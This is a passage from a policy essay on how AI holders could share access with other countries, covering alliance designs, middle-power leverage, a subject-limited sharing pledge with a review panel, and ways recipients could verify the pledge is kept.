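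O'Keefe recognises that a member might leave and keep any chips and weights it had already received. Sharing should therefore help members while remaining "robust to their defection". That favours hosted access or reserved computing time over weights, because the alliance can end either one when a member breaks the rules. But the alliance could also cut off a member that had followed the rules. O'Keefe wants recipients to have a leading role in designing the benefits, which might reduce this risk but wouldn't give them control of the machines.

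Stored answers avoid part of this conflict. If the alliance published its work on malaria as it went along, nobody could take the answers away from a member, and a member that left could do little harm with them.

### Advice to middle powers

Middle powers, countries with some influence but no leading AI company, can also try to ensure that breaking a promise to them would hurt whoever made it. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, 2026) advises them to look for leverage. Being a chosen partner was evidently not enough to keep access to Mythos, since Washington cut off all foreign access less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended the system to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries.

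The article says a country's strategy should depend on how fast AI is advancing and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the means and the motive to restrict its best models. A country's best protection is then to control something the AI industry can't do without. O'Keefe notes, for example, that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the gap is small, a country can switch to an open model, so a broken promise harms it much less.

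This advice assumes that holders want to stay ahead and will share with those they can't risk offending. That may be realistic, but the advice is little help to a country such as Malawi, which has no comparable chokepoint.

Countries without much leverage could act together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that collectively they can keep a meaningful degree of choice. Suppose Washington would gain 10 by cutting off any one of 12 countries, and each country could impose a loss of 1 on it. None could deter Washington alone, but if all 12 responded whenever it cut off one of them, its loss of 12 would exceed its gain. But Washington could offer some of them better terms to stay out, and if three accepted, the other nine could impose a loss of only 9, which would not be enough to deter it.

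Leverage works better on a government that withholds a model to keep an advantage than on one that withholds it for safety. A government that wants to protect its sales will weigh them against the harm from retaliation, while one that expects the model to help terrorists may accept serious harm and still refuse to share it.

### A pledge limited by kind of question

A holder could keep its promise more easily if the promise excluded questions it would later want to refuse. Dennis and colleagues think countries might be able to share AI without the abilities important to national security, but they expect this to be difficult in practice and think it might leave recipients with less of value.

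Such a pledge could sort subjects into three lists. The open list would include crop disease, routine medical care, weather and pure mathematics. The holder would answer questions on these subjects and publish the answers unless the asker had a good reason for privacy, as an electricity company would when asking about its own faults. The closed list would contain weapons, cyberattacks and methods of building better AI, and the holder would promise nothing about these. All other subjects would go on a borderline list.

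The closed list should openly include subjects the holder withholds for its own advantage. If the holder admits from the start that it won't share its AI research, recipients can plan around that. If it instead promises to share everything "safe", it will be tempted to call its trade secrets dangerous. The United States promised Britain "full" cooperation on atomic energy and then withheld the designs Britain most wanted. If it had promised less, Britain would have been disappointed earlier but less misled.

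An automatic filter could do the first sorting, but it would make mistakes. Suppose states ask 10,000 questions a year, of which 200 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous questions and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the harmless ones will stop 190 dangerous questions, miss 10, and stop 490 harmless ones. Someone would have to review all 680 stopped questions, about 13 a week, and nearly three quarters of them would be harmless. Although the holder can block a user, it can't recall a published answer, so it should check answers again before publishing them.

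The holder knows its model best, but it shouldn't decide borderline cases alone, since it could use safety as an excuse to protect its lead. Recipients would lean toward releasing answers, and they would not bear most of the harm if an answer helped someone attack the holder's country. A better choice would be a panel with one member named by the holder, one by the recipients and a third acceptable to both. To refuse an answer, the panel would have to describe the harm that might result and who might cause it. If the panel didn't decide within, say, two weeks, the holder would have to answer, except on a few listed subjects, such as dangerous viruses, where the request would be refused.

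The panel could often release part of an answer. For example, a ministry might ask which changes in a flu virus would let it escape next year's vaccine. The panel could release advice on which strains the vaccine should cover and withhold a list of the most effective mutations. To decide what to release, its members would have to read the full answer, so they could leak it themselves. They would probably have to work on the holder's premises, under rules like those for officials who handle state secrets.

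The holder's government would also have to sign the pledge. Otherwise it could overrule the panel with an export order, and the company would have to obey. The government is much more likely to sign if the open list covers malaria and crop disease than if it covers everything the model can do.

Recipients would need a way to check that the holder was keeping its word. The panel could publish how many questions it received, how many it refused and why. It could also submit harmless test questions under different countries' names and send the same questions through an ordinary paid account. If the paid account consistently got better answers, the recipients would know that the holder was giving them a weaker model.
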